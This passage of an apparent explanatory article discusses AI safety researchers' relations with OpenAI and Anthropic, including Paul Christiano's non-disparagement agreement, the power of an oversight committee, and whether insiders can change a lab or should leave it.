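One reader thought it was unethical to do technical work for OpenAI but defended the board role, trusting Christiano to leave and say why if he found the oversight was not real. Another reader pointed out that when Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he had presumably signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He had never mentioned one publicly.

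Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement and had not discussed it in public. He gave a timeline and his analysis of how this had happened, which the first reader found fairly reasonable. Another commenter asked about a published summary of the agreement. According to the summary, the agreement also barred former employees for life from interfering in OpenAI's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors, and OpenAI could make their shares worthless if they revealed the agreement. Christiano disagreed with the summary's legal and practical analysis. He said he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still owned none.

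His answer removes his most obvious financial reason to protect the company. But the case for trusting him on the board depends on his willingness to speak up, and for about five years he did not tell the public about a restriction on what he could say.

### How much can one person change from inside?

Christiano is counting on OpenAI's leaders to listen to a committee, or at least obey it. He said he was encouraged by how seriously they took the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just called for binding rules and for labs to slow down voluntarily. But Holden Karnofsky had joined an earlier OpenAI board with similar hopes, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 could not enforce their decision. The new committee may be harder to ignore because its authority is written into an agreement with a state official, but only a serious conflict would show whether OpenAI's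 leaders would obey it.

Marks and Hubinger need less from their managers. Their choice makes sense if their research helps safety more than it helps Anthropic's products, and if they remain free to say what they said in September. Both contradicted companies' usual reassurances without having to resign, which counts against the idea that nobody inside a lab can speak honestly. The protester in the LessWrong post needs much more, probably including many colleagues who also stop working, because one person who stops is easy to sideline.

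Coxon assumed that he could do more by leaving. That is easier to believe for someone in pretraining, since he thought his daily work added to the danger. But he had an audience because he had worked at both companies, and Kulveit had made a similar point about Daniel Kokotajlo that summer. A LessWrong reader therefore asked whether people who oppose the labs should join one, do as they are told long enough to gain some credibility, and only then refuse. They would spend those months helping to build what they wanted to stop.
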